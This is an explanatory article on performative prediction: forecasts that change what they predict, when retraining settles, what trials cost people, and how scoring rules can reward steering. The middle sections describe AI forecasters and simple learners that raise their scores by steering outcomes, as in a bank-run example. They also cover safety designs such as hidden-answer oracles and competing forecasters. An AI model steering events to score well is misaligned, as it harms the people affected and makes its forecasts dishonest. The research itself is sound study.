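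A forecaster can also rule out some models without deploying them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that evaluates these models on data from a deployed one and allows for the most that the data could shift. Suppose the 75% coin model is in use, with an error of 0.1875, and the forecaster knows that ε is at most 0.2. On the current data, a model that forecasts 50% for everyone has an error of 0.25. Deploying it would change θ by 0.25, which could lower that error by at most 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. Its error would still be at least 0.20, which is higher than 0.1875, so the forecaster can rule it out.

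*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds a stable mixture of several models, from which the institution chooses at random. The algorithm needs exponentially fewer deployments than an earlier general method, even if people's reactions change abruptly. But a stable mixture does not necessarily have a low performative risk, so this reduction does not carry over to the search for an optimum.

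### What the trials cost the people in them

Every trial deployment involves decisions about real people. In the bank example, a forecast of 10% led to a default rate three percentage points higher than a forecast of 4% did. To learn the value of k, the bank could test the higher forecast on 1,000 borrowers who would otherwise have received the lower one. Thirty more of them would then default, losing their credit standing and perhaps their homes.

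The standard way to evaluate a search is by its regret, the total amount by which the performative risk of the trial models exceeds that of the optimal model. Regret measures the bank's prediction errors but not what happens to the borrowers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest borrowing methods from safe reinforcement learning, which studies how systems can learn by trial and error without taking dangerous actions. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic list safe exploration among the open problems and ask whether forecasters should aim for something other than the optimum.

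Smaller trials harm fewer people but may give misleading results. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what a forecaster can infer about all potential users of an app from its existing users when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, the existing users behave as predicted and everyone else does the opposite. The forecaster then sees excellent results in the trial and poor ones after the full launch. Rodemann and colleagues find a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

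### Whose loss the forecaster minimises

Performative risk is the average of the loss the forecaster has chosen. If that loss is squared error, whether a model is stable or optimal doesn't depend on whether people are better off. In the school example, forecasting 0% for everyone and forecasting 100% for everyone are equally optimal, although four times as many students drop out when the forecast is 100%.

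Steering can also widen differences between groups. Suppose the event in the first coin example is a student dropping out. The stable model leads to dropout rates of 75% for type A and 25% for type B. The optimal model raises the rate for type A to 76.7% and lowers it for type B to 23.3%. The total number of dropouts stays the same, but the school's predictions are more accurate because the two rates are further apart.

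When people can adapt to a model, the optimal one may also make things harder for the qualified people it is meant to identify. A lender that expects applicants to polish their records can set the bar so high that polishing is not worthwhile for unqualified applicants, but creditworthy applicants then have to do more to clear it. Researchers call the effort required of creditworthy applicants "social burden". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that assuming perfectly rational applicants leads to an optimal rule with a higher social burden than those derived from a broad class of alternative assumptions.

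*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) studies people in a network who react to predictions about one another. It shows that accuracy and social welfare can conflict, and that when feedback is strong enough, several outcomes can be equally accurate but differ in welfare.

The forecaster can include welfare in the loss. Miller and colleagues suggest that a lender add a penalty for data with a high default rate. In the school example, if the school adds 0.1 to the loss for each student who drops out, the average loss is 0.22 for a forecast of 0%, 0.28 for 100% and 0.30 for 50%, so 0% becomes the only optimal forecast.

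The penalty has no effect on retraining, because the number of dropouts in the school's records is already fixed and the penalty is therefore the same for every model the school might fit. The stable forecast remains 50%, and half of the students still drop out. To benefit from the penalty, the school has to anticipate how students will react to a forecast before publishing it.

Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic note that the loss can even consist of the outcome alone, with no term for accuracy. The school would then publish whichever forecast led to the fewest dropouts, whether or not it was true. The 0% forecast is false for one student in five. If students notice this and stop believing the forecasts, k will fall and the 0% forecast will keep fewer of them in school.

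## Whether scoring a forecaster on accuracy rewards steering

A newspaper that hires a forecaster, or a company that trains an AI system to forecast, usually rewards accuracy. A well-chosen reward makes honest forecasting the best strategy as long as the forecasts don't affect events. When they do, the same reward can give the forecaster an incentive to change events.

### Why honesty pays when forecasts have no effect

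A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a reward. The rule is proper if forecasters can never expect a higher score from reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report lowers their expected score. Squared error, with lower errors earning more, is strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 70% and reports p. The expected squared error is

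0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

The report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when p is 0.7. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the weather.

Some reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. If the newspaper penalized forecasters by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would do best to report 100%. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. It scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. With its sign reversed, this rule is the loss that developers use to train language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*.

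### The step that fails

Now suppose the forecast affects the event, and let q be the event's probability after the forecaster publishes p. As in the coin example, the expected squared error is the squared mismatch plus the uncertainty:

(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The proof that honest reporting is optimal assumes that q stays fixed when the report changes. Here q changes with p, so the forecaster can also lower the second term by steering.

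A forecast is at a fixed point when it matches its own effects, so that p equals q. There, a small change in p barely alters the first term, which is already at its minimum, but it changes the second at a rate of k × (1 − 2q). That rate is zero only if k is zero or q is 50%. Otherwise the forecaster can score better by moving away from the fixed point. Even at 50%, the fixed point may be the worst forecast, as in the earlier example where the probability was 0.2 + 0.6p.

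A different proper rule does not solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, and every fixed point that gives each outcome some chance, there is a reaction under which another forecast scores higher. This holds even if the reaction is weak enough to have only one fixed point. They also show that for a reaction drawn at random from a broad class of smooth reactions, the chance that such a fixed point has the best score is zero.

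In their example of a bank run, a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability of a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the formula they chose for the readers' reaction, publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes the probability of a run equal to the forecast. The forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected squared error of 0.09. But a forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely, so its expected squared error is only 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. A system that maximised its score would therefore forecast a 100% chance of a run, even though an honest forecast of 10% would have given the bank a 90% chance of avoiding one.

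### How large the distortion can be

Oesterheld and colleagues also give an upper limit on the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probability. With squared error and two outcomes, the gap is at most k times the forecast's distance from 50%, so it cannot exceed 10 points when k is 0.2. In the coin example, the best-scoring forecast was 33.3 points from 50% and 6.7 points from the actual probability, which is exactly the limit.

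In their simulations with straight-line reactions, the largest gaps reached this limit for every k up to 0.5. With stronger reactions the gap shrank, because outcomes then follow the forecast closely. Across 948 randomly generated reactions with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the forecast and the actual probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps. These figures are for a forecaster who knows exactly how people will react, and without that knowledge a forecaster would have trouble exploiting the reaction.

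For two outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit on k can write a rule that makes the gap as small as desired, but the penalties have to grow exponentially with the forecast. If k can be as high as 0.5 and the permitted gap is one percentage point, an exponential rule has to penalize the same small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily near two-thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy at some probabilities and a few cents at others. An AI system trained this way might learn very little about probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with the same guarantee has this imbalance, and that with three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

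Even with a small gap, a forecaster can have a reason to steer. If several forecasts would each be accurate once published, the special rule still favours either the highest or the lowest of them. The newspaper's system would be nearly honest, but it would have a reason to steer towards either a quiet week or a bank run.

### Two ways to build a prediction machine

Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about an imaginary prediction machine. Suppose engineers build two versions of it. The first estimates how well each forecast it could publish would score, taking into account the forecast's own effects, and publishes the one with the best score. Asked about the bank, it says a run is certain. The second has only learned to fit past records. Its forecasts could not change those records, so steering never improved its score in training.

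Treutlein and Hudson, two of Oesterheld's co-authors, analyse what the second version might do if it accounts for readers' reactions. It calculates what would follow from a forecast, takes that result as given, and adjusts the forecast to match. In the bank example, a forecast of 50% would lead to a run 47.6% of the time, so the machine lowers its forecast and recalculates until it settles at 10%. If it starts at 70%, it settles at 90%. It can settle only at a fixed point, and its starting point determines which one. The forecast is honest in both cases, but the machine may still cause a run by accident.

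Real training methods resemble one version or the other depending on technical details. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes a model's parameters in small steps that would have lowered its error on an observed outcome. Each step treats the outcome as given, so under suitable conditions the method leads to fixed points even if the model trains on live events that its forecasts affect. Other methods try different forecasts and reinforce those that scored well, or learn the average score that each forecast earns. Those scores reflect the forecast's influence as well as its accuracy, including the k × (1 − 2q) term, so these methods lead to steering. An automated search that compares learning algorithms by their total error over a long period also leads to steering.

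A model trained on the past could still steer. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen. A model may learn to search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, and keep doing so after deployment, when its forecasts affect outcomes. Competition between companies could also favour models that steer, since their records would look more accurate.

Demski's readers argued about whether the machine would have to recognise itself to steer events. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, proposed a "dualist" version, whose model of the world might include the Predict-O-Matic as one more object to predict. If the machine doesn't know that this object is itself, it can't deliberately exploit its own influence. An experiment published the following year showed that steering can develop without this knowledge.

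### Steering in very simple learners

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave a learner two random numbers to forecast at every step. Both numbers averaged zero, so the best forecast for each was zero. But if the learner's forecast for the second number was above 0.5, the first number would be exactly zero at the next step, and so easy to predict. Exaggerating the second forecast reduced accuracy at that step but improved it at the next. The learner had no other information, and its forecasts were just two adjustable numbers.

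With ordinary gradient descent, the learners almost never steered. The researchers then kept the same measure of error but added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to exaggerate had an easier number to predict, so they scored better and the procedure copied them. In large populations the learners often steered, especially when replacements were frequent.

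In a second test, cooperating lowered a learner's reward by half a point in the current round and raised it by one point in the next. The researchers trained the learners on the current round's reward alone, which should have taught them never to cooperate. Population-based training again produced the unwanted behaviour, in this case cooperation. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, also produced it in three out of five runs without a population. These learners mostly repeated their previous move, so when they cooperated, they had usually cooperated in the round before, and the reward from that earlier cooperation made the current move look better than it was.

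The third experiment simulated a news site. Seeing an article at the top of the page increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the site less. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions of clicks more accurate, but readers' interests also changed faster and further than under ordinary training. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before selection can lead it to steer. Krueger and colleagues built the readers' reactions into the simulation, so it doesn't measure how strongly real readers respond.

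They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's influence benefits the next. This greatly reduced steering in the two small tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models first learn by predicting existing text, which their predictions can't change. Some developers then train them on forecasting questions. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model made several forecasts for each of many questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The questions already had known answers, but the researchers restricted the model to information from before a cutoff date. They then trained it to prefer the forecasts that came closer to the outcome. Since the events were over, this training could not reward influence on them. But if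 a company rewarded a model for the accuracy of forecasts its customers had acted on, it could reward steering.

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that directly tests whether language models used as forecasters account for their own influence on what they predict. Researchers could test this by asking a model the same question twice, telling it once that its answer will guide a decision and once that nobody will read it.

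*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) provides some older evidence on whether models recognise AI-written text. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote an article about AI and then attributed it to "an AI writer". When the author line came at the beginning instead, the model filled in "Sophia". Its later training may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI system. Recognising such text is only a first step, because the model would also have to predict how readers will react.

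### Scoring answers that nobody reads

AI safety researchers use the word "oracle" for an AI system that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes hiding a small, randomly chosen share of an oracle's answers. An automatic system scores the hidden answers once the outcomes are known. People read the rest, which earn no score. The oracle can therefore maximise its score by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram of causes and effects, in which the oracle has no incentive to influence the world because the actual outcome no longer affects its score.

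The drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if its forecast were hidden, while readers usually want to know what will happen once it is published. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to forecast profits almost perfectly when the forecast was hidden, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, the network published 6 and the company earned 7.8. The correct public forecast would have been 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

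This can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want the answers to be self-defeating. A forecast of what would happen if nobody heard the warning tells them what to prevent.

The method also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from the hidden answers, so it trains slowly if few are hidden. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment without seeing the oracle's answer. People can't simply ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might forecast a world in which they read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only within the system's internal planning model. No real answers have to be withheld, but the model must correctly predict what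 would happen if they were.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

Boeken and colleagues showed that forecasting the outcome of each possible decision can make a correct forecast possible where none was before. But a forecaster may still gain by publishing an incorrect one. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to a hospital. One treatment cures 50% of patients and another cures 25%. The hospital asks a forecaster about both, chooses the treatment with the better forecast, and pays the forecaster according to the logarithmic scoring rule.

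If the forecaster is honest, the hospital chooses the first treatment and the expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that the first treatment cures only 20%, the hospital chooses the second. Three-quarters of patients then stay ill, which makes the outcome easier to predict and raises the expected score to −0.56. The hospital never discovers the lie because it never uses the first treatment.

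Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike prevents this if the decision-maker always chooses the option with the best forecast. The hospital could sometimes choose at random, so that any forecast might be tested, but some patients would then receive a treatment the hospital believes is worse. It could instead pay the forecaster for each cure. This works if the hospital can express everything it wants from a treatment as a single number, which is often difficult.

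### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and pay each the difference between their own score and the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because that raises everyone's score.

Suppose the hospital asks two forecasters, uses the more favourable forecast for each treatment, and rewards each forecaster with its own score minus the other's. If one claims a 20% cure rate for the first treatment and the other honestly reports 50%, the hospital chooses the first treatment. The dishonest forecaster has an expected logarithmic score of −0.92 and the honest one −0.69, so the dishonest one expects to lose 0.22 and the honest one to gain the same amount. If both lie and the hospital chooses the second treatment, they receive nothing, and either could gain by telling the truth.

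Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own reports, the decision-maker chooses the best option and all forecasters are honest about it. Among rules that treat all outcomes the same and all forecasters the same, only those based on this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve this. Forecasters lose nothing by being honest about the other options, but they may not gain anything.

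Hudson also tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. Without competition, the models became better at predicting the results of the actions the decision-maker chose, but worse on average across all eight actions. The decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With competition, the models became more accurate on both measures, and the decision-maker's results continued to improve. Competition also removed most of the steering from models that had already learned it.

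The proof assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities. In the simulation, competition still worked when two versions of the same model disagreed slightly, but Hudson has not tested it on real-world data. The list of options also has to be detailed enough. In one of Hudson's examples, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what he would order. A forecaster who predicts that he won't enjoy his lunch could lead him to order something cheap, making the prediction more likely to come true. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search even a very long list with few comparisons. The method is harder to apply to the newspaper's bank-run forecast, because thousands of depositors read it and each decides separately.

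## When repeated retraining settles and when it does not

An institution can retrain a model without knowing how people react to it. In the simple equation from the first section, each new forecast then equals the last outcome:

next forecast = s + k × last forecast

Whether these forecasts settle depends on k.

### The same loop with different values of k

Suppose a platform forecasts how many seconds visitors will spend watching a video. If the forecast is zero and the video gets no prominence, they watch for 40 seconds on average, so s is 40. The platform trains its first model on those visits and forecasts 40. If k is 0.5, retraining raises the forecast to 60, then 70, and further rounds bring it closer to the fixed point, s / (1 − k), which is 80.

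The country road in the first section also has an s of 40, but its k is −0.5. Its forecasts swing above and below the fixed point of 26.7 minutes, and each swing is half as large as the one before.

Other values of k lead to very different results from the same start:

| k | Successive forecasts | Fixed point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40, 60, 70, 75, 77.5 | 80 | Settles from one side |
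| −0.5 | 40, 20, 30, 25, 27.5 | 26.7 | Settles in shrinking swings |
| 1 | 40, 80, 120, 160, 200 | None | Grows by 40 each round |
| −1 | 40, 0, 40, 0, 40 | 20 | Cycles forever |
| 1.2 | 40, 88, 145.6, 214.7, 297.7 | −200 | Grows faster and faster |
| −1.2 | 40, −8, 49.6, −19.5, 63.4 | 18.2 | Swings wider and wider |

If a fixed point exists, each round of retraining multiplies the difference between the forecast and that point by k. When k is −1.2, a correct forecast still exists, because the trip would take 18.2 minutes if the app forecast 18.2 minutes. But retraining stays at that forecast only if it starts exactly there, because any difference changes sign and grows by a fifth each round.

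In practice, outcomes have limits, which stop the growth. A trip can't take −8 minutes, and if the country road takes at least 10 minutes even when it is empty, the forecasts for k = −1.2 are 40, 10, 28, 10, 28 and keep alternating between 10 and 28. If the video lasts 600 seconds and k is 1.2, the eighth forecast reaches 600 and later ones stay there. That forecast is correct, since visitors now watch to the end. But the forecast for a video half as appealing, with an s of 20, would also reach 600, so the platform can no longer tell the two videos apart.

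When the reaction is curved, whether retraining settles at a fixed point depends on how steep the curve is near that point. In the earlier bank-run example, forecasts of 5%, 32% and 95% of depositors withdrawing were all correct. Suppose the agency publishes forecasts for a series of identical banks and always uses the share that withdrew from the last one. If it starts at 33%, its next forecasts are about 34%, 37%, 43%, 58%, 90% and 95%, and the later banks fail. If it starts at 31%, the forecasts are about 30%, 27%, 21%, 6% and 5%, and the later banks survive. Retraining moves away from 32%, where k is 2.25, and settles at 5% or 95%, where the curve is flat.

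### A condition for settling

For models with many parameters, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ / β

As before, ε is how far the data can shift when the parameters change. The other two numbers describe the loss. Gamma (γ) measures its strong convexity, which is the least the slope of the loss rises when the parameters move by one unit. Beta (β) measures its smoothness, which is the most the slope can change when either the parameters or the data change by one unit. When γ is large, the loss has a narrow valley, and a change in the data moves its bottom only a little, but a large β means that even a small change in the data can tilt the valley sharply.

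To see where the condition comes from, suppose the bank could deploy either of two models whose parameters are a distance d apart. The data that result from them differ by at most εd. The bank then fits a new model to each set of data. The model fitted to the second set lies where the slope of the loss on that set is zero. On the first set, the slope at the same point can be at most βεd, because the data differ by no more than εd. But the loss on the first set gets steeper by at least γ for every unit of distance from its lowest point, so a point with a slope of βεd or less must lie within βεd/γ of it. The two new models are therefore no further apart than

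(εβ / γ) × d

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining always brings two models closer together. There can't be two stable models, since retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together. The distance between successive models also shrinks with each retraining, so they approach a limit, which is the stable model. This last step is the Banach fixed-point theorem, which, unlike Brouwer's theorem, also gives a way to reach the fixed point.

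The factor εβ/γ limits how many rounds of retraining it takes to get close to the stable model. With a factor of 0.5, seven rounds reduce the distance to that model to less than a hundredth of what it was. With a factor of 0.9, the same reduction can take 44 rounds.

The simple equation, y = s + kθ, is a special case. When a model forecasts a single average, θ, and the outcome is y, the squared error is (θ − y)² and its slope is 2(θ − y). The slope changes by 2 for each unit of change in θ or y, so γ and β are both 2 and γ/β is 1. One unit of change in θ moves the data by |k|, the size of k without its sign, so the condition is that |k| is below 1, which matches the table.

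The condition cannot be relaxed in general, because retraining fails to settle when |k| is exactly 1. But retraining can still settle in some cases where the condition fails, because ε also measures shifts in the data that don't affect the fitted model. Suppose half of all outcomes are 10 plus three times the forecast and half are 10 minus three times the forecast. The data move by three units for each unit of change in the forecast, so ε is 3 and the condition fails. But the average outcome is always 10, so retraining with squared loss reaches a forecast of 10 in one round and stays there.

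An institution also can't meet the condition by measuring the parameters in different units. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) note in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that changing the units to halve ε also halves γ/β.

### When one of the conditions fails

Perdomo and colleagues also constructed cases in which retraining never settles because one of the conditions fails. The simplest has the same jump as the epidemic example, with an outcome of 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. A model that forecasts 1 produces an outcome of 0, so the next model forecasts 0, which produces an outcome of 1, and the forecasts keep alternating between 1 and 0.

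Retraining can also fail to settle when a stable model exists and the feedback is arbitrarily weak, if the loss is linear. Suppose the parameter θ can be anything from −1 to 1, the outcome y is ε × θ, and the loss is y × θ. If θ is 0, the outcome is 0 and every model fits equally well, so 0 is stable. If the deployed θ is even slightly positive, the outcome is positive, and the loss on those data is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, so the next model is 1. Retraining then alternates between 1 and −1, even if ε is a millionth. Because the loss has no curvature, the best model is at one end of the range whenever y is not 0, and a tiny change in the data can move it to the other end.

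Perdomo and colleagues suggest remedying this case by adding a multiple of θ² to the loss. If the loss is y × θ + θ²/2 and ε is 0.1, each new model is −0.1 times the last. Starting from 1, the models go 1, −0.1, 0.01 and quickly approach 0.

A sharp corner in the loss can also cause a cycle. In one example, the loss is flat up to a corner and then rises steeply, with a smooth term added to make it strongly convex. The corner's position depends on the data, and each retraining moves the model to the corner set by the previous model's data. With an ε of 0.1, retraining alternates between 2 and −5.

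The theorem does not cover most neural networks, because their loss is not strongly convex in their parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) instead assume that the loss is strongly convex in the predictions. Squared error meets this requirement for any model, because it is quadratic in the prediction. They also assume a limit on how far the data shift when the predictions change, so strong feedback can still prevent convergence.

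### A simulation with credit records

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation using the records of 18,357 borrowers, 45% of whom had defaulted. A bank predicted default from ten features. Applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many open credit lines they had, and how many real-estate loans they had. In each round, applicants lowered their predicted risk by shifting each of these features by ε times the model's weight on that feature. The bank then retrained its model on the altered records.

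The researchers set ε to 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to converge when it was too large. In a smaller version with two features, strong feedback made the models oscillate.

Only an ε of 0.01 met the theorem's condition, because γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2 in this simulation, so the threshold was no higher than 0.027. A version of retraining that takes a single small step towards the best model in each round also converged when ε was small, although none of the four values met its stricter condition. Retraining can therefore settle well outside the range in which the theorems guarantee it.

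The simulation covers only one kind of feedback. Applicants changed their features, but the changes never affected whether they defaulted, and the simulation left out the higher interest that pushes borrowers into default in the bank example. Applicants also started each round from their original records, so their changes did not accumulate. Mofakhami and colleagues ran a similar credit experiment with a neural network, in which applicants replaced some of their features with those of other people. Their model also converged less easily when the feedback was stronger.

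### Partial updates and older data

An institution can also move its forecasts only part of the way towards the latest outcomes. On the country road with a k of −1.2, full updates make the forecasts swing wider and wider. Suppose the app instead moves each forecast halfway from the last forecast to the last trip time. After a forecast of 40, the equation gives a trip time of −8, so the next forecast is 16. The trip then takes 20.8 minutes, and the forecast after that is 18.4, close to the fixed point of 18.2.

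Half-steps do not make the forecasts settle for the video with a k of 1.2. The forecasts run 40, 64, 90.4 and keep growing, though more slowly than with full steps. When a forecast is too high in a self-defeating loop, the outcome is too low, so a compromise between the two is closer to the fixed point. In a self-fulfilling loop with k above 1, a forecast that is too high produces an even higher outcome, so any step towards that outcome moves the forecast further from the fixed point.

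Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied gradient descent, which takes partial steps of this kind. They proved that it converges when ε is below γ/β, the steps are small enough, and the stable model isn't at the edge of the permitted range. At or above that threshold, it can fail to converge whatever the step size. ε measures the size of the feedback but not its direction, so the threshold has to allow for loops like the video's, even though retraining in small steps would settle in the country road example.

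Training on older data as well as the latest has a similar effect. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that methods that combine data from several earlier rounds converge for a broader class of problems than retraining on the last round alone. For the country road, a model trained on an equal mix of the last two rounds would settle when k is −1.2, though slowly and with swings along the way. For the video, the mix would again only slow the growth.

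### Adding a penalty for large forecasts

Engineers often add a term to the loss that penalises large parameters or predictions, usually to prevent the model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Hardt shows that this technique, called regularisation, can also control feedback, even in self-fulfilling loops where k is above 1.

He adds δ times the square of the forecast to the squared error, where δ (delta) is a number the institution chooses. The best forecast for each type of case is then the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, so

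next forecast = (s + k × last forecast) / (1 + δ)

The forecasts settle whenever |k| is below 1 + δ, so a large enough δ makes them settle however strong the feedback is. They settle at s / (1 + δ − k), and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to this value by k / (1 + δ).

Suppose every video has a quality score, s is a tenth of that score, and k is 1.2. For a video with a score of 60, s is 6. Without a penalty, its forecasts run 6, 13.2, 21.8 and grow without limit. With a penalty δ of 0.5, they run 4, 7.2, 9.8, 11.8 and approach 20, which is one third of the quality score. Each round, the distance to 20 shrinks to 0.8 times what it was. A video with a score of 30 settles at 10, also one third of its score, so the forecasts end up proportional to quality even though the platform never observes it directly.

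The forecasts are wrong. When the platform forecasts 20 seconds, visitors watch for 6 + 1.2 × 20 = 30 seconds. If it corrected the forecast to 30, they would watch for 42. A heavier penalty makes the forecasts settle sooner but also makes them smaller. With a δ of 2.4, each round multiplies a forecast's distance from its settling point by about 0.35, and the forecast for the better video settles at 2.7 seconds.

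Hardt also shows that a platform can calculate k from two successive updates and then work out the exact stable forecasts of the original, unpenalised loss. When k is above 1, however, ranking videos by those forecasts reverses the correct order, which the penalised forecasts preserve. At k = 1.2, the stable forecast is 6 / (1 − 1.2), or −30 seconds, for the video with a score of 60, and −15 seconds for the one with a score of 30.

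### Keeping only the ranking

A platform that uses its forecasts only to rank videos doesn't need their absolute size. It can rescale them after each round to keep their overall size fixed, so that only their proportions change. Hardt calls this normalisation and proves that it works for any positive k, without a penalty.

He treats the forecasts for all the videos as an arrow with one coordinate per video, and the quality scores as another arrow. If the angle between them is zero, the forecasts are proportional to quality. If it is a right angle and both sets of numbers average zero, the forecasts are uncorrelated with quality. Normalising keeps the forecast arrow's length at 1, so only its direction can change.

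Suppose the first model ranks videos by the brightness of their preview images, which has nothing to do with quality. How long people watch each video then depends partly on its quality and partly on its ranking, and the next model learns both effects. In each round, quality pushes the ranking in the same direction again, while the feedback only repeats the previous model's ranking. Brightness therefore accounts for a shrinking share of the ranking.

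If a is the strength of the quality signal, Hardt's result is that each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle by at most

k / (a + k)

With 10% quality and 90% ranking influence, a is 0.1 and k is 0.9, so the factor is 0.9. The model that ranks by brightness starts at 90 degrees, where the tangent of half the angle is 1. After 22 rounds, that tangent is at most 0.9²², or about 0.098, so the angle is at most about 11 degrees. The correlation between forecast and quality has then risen from 0 to at least 0.98.

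Plain retraining would also work in this example, because k is below 1. It would even be slightly faster, coming within about 6 degrees of quality after 22 rounds. Normalisation becomes necessary when the feedback is stronger. Suppose a is 1 and k is 9, which keeps the ratio the same. The normalised forecasts again come within about 11 degrees of quality after at most 22 rounds. With plain retraining, the forecasts grow without limit and their direction stays at least about 83 degrees from quality, because the feedback magnifies the brightness in the first ranking as fast as it magnifies quality.

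The time needed depends on how weak the signal is. With 1% quality and 99% ranking influence, the factor is 0.99, and the guarantee of 11 degrees takes 231 rounds instead of 22. That is less than eight months for a platform that retrains daily, but about 19 years for one that retrains monthly. The guarantee also doesn't cover negative k, so it doesn't apply to the traffic app.

### What the stable-signal results assume

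Hardt proves his results for an idealised loop and does not test them on data from a real platform. The results realistically allow deployment to change how common each kind of case is. Even if a platform shows bright videos a thousand times as often as dark ones, the best forecast for each kind stays the same. The results also require every kind of case to keep appearing in the data with its outcome, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on observed outcomes can undermine convergence to a stable model.

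Most of the results also assume unlimited data. With limited data, each round adds chance errors, which the feedback carries into later rounds. Suppose the average watching time in each round's records is typically off from the true average by one second. In the simple equation, the forecasts then get close to the fixed point but keep varying around it by about 1 / √(1 − k²) seconds, which is 1.2 seconds if k is 0.5 and 2.3 seconds if k is 0.9.

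The first guarantees for limited data were weak for models with many features. Perdomo and colleagues required ε to be below half the usual threshold, and the number of cases required grew exponentially with the number of features. If ε is 0.2 and the permitted distance from the stable model is 0.1, each extra feature multiplies the required number of cases by 50, ignoring constants.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues removed this exponential growth. They analysed models that learn from one case at a time, such as a traffic app that updates after each trip. The app can deploy the new model after every update or make many updates before deploying. Both methods converge under the usual threshold. In their experiments, deploying every update generally worked better when feedback was weak, and waiting worked better when it was strong. Hardt proves that learning from single cases also works with his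 penalty if the updates shrink over time. If they stay the same size, the model keeps moving around near its target.

The results for the penalty assume that the reaction is affine, meaning a fixed part plus a multiple of the forecast. This relationship can be a straight line on a transformed scale instead. For yes-or-no outcomes, it is enough that the logarithm of the odds responds in a straight line and that the platform trains with logarithmic loss. The probability then follows an S-shaped curve. But on any scale, a straight line crosses the diagonal at most once unless it coincides with it, so the assumption rules out the bank run, which has three correct forecasts. It also rules out the jump in the epidemic example.

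The ranking is reliable only if k is the same for every video. Hardt proves that penalised forecasts still settle when k varies from case to case, but each settles at its own multiple of s. Suppose a lecture has a quality score of 60 and a k of 0.6, while a short clip has a score of 50 and a k of 1.2 because visitors are more likely to watch a clip at the top of the page. With a δ of 0.5, the forecast for the lecture settles at 6.7 and the one for the clip at 16.7. The platform ranks the clip above the lecture because the clip's views respond more to being ranked first. Normalising does not fix this in general. Hardt's proof for uneven feedback requires that applying the feedback to the true quality scores multiplies them all by the same factor.

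The signal and the feedback can also change over time. If |k| always stays below 1 + δ by some margin, the influence of the first model still fades, but the forecasts may not settle on fixed values. For example, if a set of videos is more popular every winter, the forecasts settle into a yearly cycle. Even a stable signal may include effects the platform does not want. A misleading title that attracts clicks wherever the video appears is part of s, just like the quality of the video, and retraining will preserve its effect.

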